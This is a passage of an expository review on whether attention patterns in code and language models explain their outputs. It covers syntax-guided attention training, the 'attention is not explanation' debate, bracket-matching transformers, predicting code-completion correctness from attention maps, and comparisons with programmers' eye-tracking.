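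No head can match such a target if a program has several tokens of the chosen type, because a head's weights must sum to 1. In `sum = num1 + num2;`, the target for identifiers gives a 1 to each of the three names, so the closest a head can get is one third for each. SyntaGuid therefore trains a head to spread its weight over a type of token, but not to link one identifier to another, which a test like CodeSyntax would require.

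The researchers used seven token types, including separators and keywords, and three kinds of statement: method signatures, `if`-`else` statements and `return` statements. They compared these with patterns from earlier work on English, which direct heads to fixed positions or neighbouring tokens. The tasks were filling gaps, finding duplicate code and translating Java into C#. Higher scores are better:

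| Guidance | Gaps filled correctly | Duplicates, F-score | Exact translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 0.941 | 59.0% |
| Fixed positions and neighbours | 65.0% | 0.948 | 60.2% |
| Token types | 65.9% | 0.946 | 60.6% |
| Statement types | 66.3% | 0.942 | 60.8% |
| Token and statement types | 67.8% | 0.950 | 61.9% |

The full method gave the best result on all three tasks. For filling gaps, it gained 3.3 points, compared with 0.4 for guidance using only fixed positions and neighbours, so the choice of tokens matters there. For finding duplicates, the simpler guidance gave most of the gain.

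Gesi and Ahmed report that SyntaGuid fixed up to 28.3 per cent of wrong predictions. That figure is for detecting duplicate code, where errors fell from 22,017 to 15,786. This is a net change, so the method may have corrected more errors than this and introduced some new ones. Errors fell by about 9 per cent in filling gaps and 7 per cent in translation.

These gains do not show that attention to semicolons or brackets is harmful. The "delimiters" that the researchers wanted CodeBERT to attend to less are the special markers at the start and end of its input, and SyntaGuid directs some heads towards separators. The scores in the table also combine all seven token types. Comparing two versions with the same number of guided heads, one trained with the separator pattern and one without it, would show whether attention to brackets and semicolons helps.

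## Whether attention shows how a model reaches its answer

An explanation of a model's answer is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what produced the answer. Suppose a model flags a function as faulty, and a tool highlights `total / 0` because those tokens received the most attention. A programmer would find that plausible. But if the model flagged the function because of a nearby comment, "fix this later", the highlight is not faithful. A highlight on a semicolon could be faithful even though few people would find it convincing.

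### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known tests of whether attention is faithful used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. These models read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then multiplied each vector by its attention weight and added up the results, and a final step turned the sum into an answer.

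*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the answer changes when the word is removed, and how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the word's vector. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and these measures was only 0.3 to 0.4. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with the sensitivity measure was about 0.65.

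Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They either shuffled the weights at random or searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", yet the model gave the same answer. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for that answer.

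For example, suppose a model gives each word in the review "what a waste" a score, then converts the weighted average of the scores into the probability that the review is positive. An average of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and −4.5 gives about 1 per cent.

| Word | Score if the model reads words separately | Score after an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| what | 0 | −4.5 |
| a | 0 | −4.4 |
| waste | −4.7 | −4.7 |

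With a weight of 0.8 on "waste" and 0.1 on each of the other words, the probability is 2 per cent in the first model and 1 per cent in the second. Moving the 0.8 to "what" raises the probability to 38 per cent in the first model but leaves it at 1 per cent in the second. The LSTM has already carried information about "waste" into the vectors of the other words, so it hardly matters which word gets the most weight.

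In one of the exceptions, a model used hospital notes to decide whether a patient had diabetes, and changing its attention weights changed its answer for patients who had the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telling words, such as the name of a drug, decide these cases.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the attention layer from the parts of the model that compute its weights, then chosen new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an answer can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

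They first checked whether the models needed attention. On two tasks of sorting news texts by topic, giving every word the same weight lowered the score by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the weights on such tasks cannot show whether attention explains the model's answers, because the model barely uses it. They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising there.

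Their main test was to train a whole new model to give the same answers as the original with different attention. It minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the answers of the new and the original model, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights. TVD measures the difference between the answers and KL the difference between the weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention different.

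Such models exist. On film reviews, one scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, although their attention clearly differed. But the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights from both models to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network. The table shows the network's scores.

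| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, and the alternative weights were much worse. The film review result is more convincing than the diabetes result, because the alternative model for film reviews was as accurate as the original, while the one for diabetes had fallen from 0.775 to 0.690. On a fourth task, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the original.

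This test shows that the original weights mark words that are informative on their own, but not that the LSTM relied on those words, as faithfulness requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a model's answer.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model trained to reproduce another model's answers with different attention must copy even its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. Testing attention this way may therefore understate how different it could be. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention in two tasks, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be freest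 to vary in tasks with a yes-or-no answer, where many different weighted sums lead to the same result. A code generator has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so its attention may have less room to vary.

### What carries over to transformers

Neither side tested a transformer. An LSTM moves information between words before the attention layer runs, so that layer can be almost redundant. In a transformer, only the attention heads move information between tokens, so shuffling the attention weights in every head would probably ruin the output.

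Changing the attention weights in a single head could easily leave a model's answer unchanged if other heads can perform the same task. Pythia, for example, had more than one set of heads that could match brackets.

The problem of mixed information does apply to transformers. A bracket's vector can already hold information about the argument beside it, so a large weight on the bracket does not show which token's information the head passed on. Contribution norms do not solve this, because they measure how much a vector adds but not where its content came from. A transformer's heads in all but the last layer are also further from the answer than the LSTM's attention layer, because they affect the answer through later layers.

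Researchers could run a version of Jain and Wallace's test on CuBERT. They could take the head that does best on function calls, move its attention weight from the bracket to the argument, and check whether the model fills a gap in the code differently. If the prediction stayed the same, the head's attention to the bracket, which CodeSyntax counts as an error, would matter little to the model's behaviour.

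### Models that match brackets

It is hard to judge whether attention is faithful when nobody knows how the model should solve the task. Dyck languages avoid this problem because they have a standard procedure. They consist only of balanced brackets of one or more types, so `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. The procedure uses a stack, a list that changes only at its end. Each opening bracket is added to the stack, and each closing bracket removes the last opening bracket. The last bracket remaining on the stack determines which closing bracket may come next.

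Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained small transformers with two layers of four heads to predict every bracket that could validly come next. When they added a symbol to mark the start of the string, one head in the second layer closely followed the stack. For `([])`, a head that does so attends as follows:

| Token | Stack afterwards | Token with the most attention |
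|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | Itself |
| `[` | `( [` | Itself |
| `]` | `(` | `(` |
| `)` | Empty | The start symbol |

At `]`, the head attends to `(`, which is still open and must be closed next, rather than to `[`, the partner of `]`. Attention to a bracket can thus be a necessary step in tracking structure. If we counted attention by token type, we would record this only as weight on delimiters, and if we tested whether `]` attends to its partner, we would count it as an error.

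The researchers called a model compatible with a stack if, for each closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its largest weight to the right token. With the start symbol, models were fully compatible on strings of training length, up to 50 brackets. Without it, the model for two bracket types was almost never compatible, yet it was nearly always right on strings of 40 to 50 brackets.

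On longer strings, with 76 to 100 brackets, that model got only 14.5 per cent completely right, compared with 93.3 per cent for the model with the start symbol. A later proof shows that a model without a stack-like pattern has not necessarily learned a method that works only for short strings, although these results might suggest it.

### Why matched brackets must cancel out

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of any length with attention that looks nothing like a stack. The first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). The second layer adds up the weighted vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length.

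The unfinished string `([]` needs `)` next, and `{[]` needs `}`. The pair `[]` makes no difference to either. In an invented example that leaves out the start symbol, `(` adds (1, 0) to the sum, `{` adds (0, 1), and the two brackets in `[]` together add (0.5, 0.5). The sums are (1.5, 0.5) for `([]` and (0.5, 1.5) for `{[]`, which are easy to tell apart.

Now put 20 copies of `[]` after the first bracket. The sums become (11, 10) and (10, 11), or (0.74, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.74) after rescaling. With more copies they become almost identical, and the model can no longer tell which bracket to close. A model that is right at every length must therefore have matched brackets that cancel out:

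$$\alpha_{[}\, v_{[} + \alpha_{]}\, v_{]} = 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight a bracket receives and $v$ is the vector that this weight multiplies. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also proved the converse, that under some technical assumptions a model that meets the condition can solve the task.

Many different weights satisfy the condition. If the two brackets' vectors point in opposite directions, the brackets can each receive 0.3 when the vectors are equal in length, or 0.4 and 0.1 when the second vector is four times as long as the first. The head can also give every token the same weight. In `([]`, the start symbol and the three brackets would then get 0.25 each. The square brackets' vectors cancel, which leaves those of the start symbol and `(`. In `([][]`, each of the six tokens gets 1/6, but the same two vectors remain, and rescaling removes the difference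 in size. The last part of the layer can then compute which bracket to close.

The researchers proved that a model with such uniform attention can generate correct strings of any length, and the ones they trained were more than 99 per cent accurate. The second layer's attention map in such a model does not show the stack, because the model keeps track of it in the vectors and the other parts of the network.

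### Attention in trained bracket models

A proof that such solutions exist does not show that ordinary training finds them, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket. Every model chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time on strings like those in training, but most of their attention maps did not look like a stack. For one string, the researchers compared maps from models trained from 40 random starting points. The total squared difference between two maps averaged 2.20, not far below the 2.85 they calculated for random maps. When they fixed the first layer in the simple form that the theorem assumes, the difference fell to 0.24, so much of the variety depended on the first layer being free to change.

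These results seem to conflict with those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose models with a start symbol did follow a stack. The number of heads may be part of the reason, since their models had four heads in each layer and only one had to produce the right pattern.

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Adding a training penalty based on the balance condition, which encouraged matched brackets to cancel, improved their accuracy on these strings. The condition depends on both the attention weights and the vectors, so an attention map, which shows only the weights, can't show whether a model meets it.

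A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy a string of brackets, and it was more than 90 per cent accurate. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which does not explain how the model copied the opening ones. The model did not need the head to copy them, because each token's own vector also passes straight through the layer.

These results are another reason not to conclude that a code model lacks a relation, such as the one between keywords and identifiers, just because the attention links are missing. It is unknown how often real code models use solutions without a readable pattern. Wen and colleagues studied tiny models and a language with no names or values, and they do not rule out readable attention in larger models. They object to judging a model by one component at a time, and they say it is still possible to trace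 how a particular model's components work together.

### Predicting whether generated code is correct

Attention maps can be useful even when they don't explain a model's answer. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict whether StarCoder2, a family of open decoders with 3 to 15 billion parameters, will complete Java code correctly. The paper's system, AP-MAE, treats each map as an image and learned from 72 million maps by reconstructing a hidden half of each. The researchers first put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention would dominate the training.

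They then used AP-MAE to sort each head's maps into groups with similar patterns, such as diagonals, vertical stripes and squares. A separate classifier predicted whether the model's next token was right from these groups alone. Half of the test cases were correct completions, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The classifier was right 55 to 60 per cent of the time for identifiers and text strings, and just over 70 per cent of the time for line endings in the largest model. The researchers do not compare these results with the probability that StarCoder2 gives its chosen token, which is often a good sign of whether a model is right.

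An attention pattern can predict success without contributing to it. Suppose an attention head shows vertical stripes on 50 routine pieces of code and none on 50 unusual ones, and the model correctly completes 35 of the routine pieces and 15 of the unusual ones. Predicting success whenever the stripes appear would be right 70 per cent of the time. But the stripes might only reflect the kind of code in the input, and removing them might not affect the model's completions.

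Katzy and colleagues also tested the heads directly by setting the output of some to zero. They chose these heads using SHAP, which estimates how much each input to a model raises or lowers its output. Here the model was the classifier and the inputs were the heads' patterns. For each task, they reran 1,000 correct completions and 1,000 incorrect ones. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct line endings in the largest model, or 13.6 per cent of the 2,000 completions. For text strings, the largest gain was 112. Accuracy collapsed when they zeroed too many heads.

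Removing a few heads raised accuracy whether the classifier had linked those heads to right or wrong answers. If the heads linked to right answers had been producing those answers, removing them should have lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that groups of components compete inside the model and that removing some heads settles the competition, but they say this needs more research. They describe their method as a way to find patterns and choose heads for closer study.

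The gain of 13.6 per cent also depends on the even split between right and wrong completions. If the intervention fixes 371 of the 1,000 wrong completions and spoils 100 of the 1,000 right ones, the net gain is 271 among the 2,000 completions. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same rates would fix 37 completions in every 1,000 and spoil 90. The intervention would make that model worse, unless there were a reliable way to predict when to use it.

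### Comparisons with programmers

Another way to judge a model's attention is to compare it with what programmers look at. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 27 programmers as they read and summarized a total of 68 Java methods. They compared the results with estimates of how much each token affected the summaries from six models or model set-ups, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama. They made these estimates with SHAP, which does not need a model's attention weights.

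The study found no general link between where models focus and where programmers look. No model's focus correlated significantly with any measure of human gaze in more than 22 per cent of the methods, and some of those correlations were negative. But any two models were significantly correlated with each other in 85 per cent. Summaries were no better when a model's focus was closer to the programmers'. The study left out brackets and semicolons, so it can't show whether models rely on them more than people do.

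The kind of measure affects the result. Li and colleagues found that models relied on method calls less than people did, whereas the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier found that neural models give more attention than people do to the names of called methods.

In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the words that models and programmers focused on in English descriptions of programming tasks, not in code. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 descriptions, on average 7 words out of about 30. The researchers then found the ten tokens that each model focused on most, using twelve measures of focus, six of them based on attention weights. They measured the overlap with the programmers' words as an F-score. The table gives the overlap for attention while the model was writing code, as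 percentages.

| Model | Tasks solved | First layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 23.7 | 31.3 | 45.2 | 39.3 |
| InCoder | 15.2 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-J | 11.6 | 26.5 | 33.1 | 39.9 |
| PolyCoder | 5.6 | 51.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| CodeParrot | 3.6 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 53.0 |

Ten words picked at random would score roughly 28 per cent, so CodeGen and GPT-J are close to chance in the first layer, but CodeGen is well above chance in the last layer. A researcher could therefore report that CodeGen's attention does or doesn't resemble a programmer's, depending on which layer they examined.

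Agreement with the programmers was not higher in more capable models either. CodeParrot solved the fewest tasks and had the highest overlap in the last layer. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the tasks, far more than any other model. Its attention weights were not available, but Kou and colleagues also measured how much the generated code changed when they replaced one word of the description at a time. On that measure, GPT-4 had the lowest agreement with the programmers.

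Comparison with programmers tests whether an explanation is plausible. A model may reach the right answer in a way that no programmer would, and an accurate explanation would then differ from the programmers' own. Programmers also differ from one another. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, the correlation between one programmer's gaze and that of the others averaged 0.38 and 0.53 in two studies of Java, and only 0.21 in a study of people looking for bugs in C.

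In the same work, researchers fine-tuned a model with about 350 million parameters, adding a penalty when its last-layer attention differed from programmers' gaze. In two of the three studies, the model's attention then correlated with the programmers' gaze more strongly than one programmer's gaze did, on average, with the others'. This could help software tools predict what a programmer will look at. But since the training rewards this match, the match is no evidence that the model's answers depend on the tokens programmers look at.
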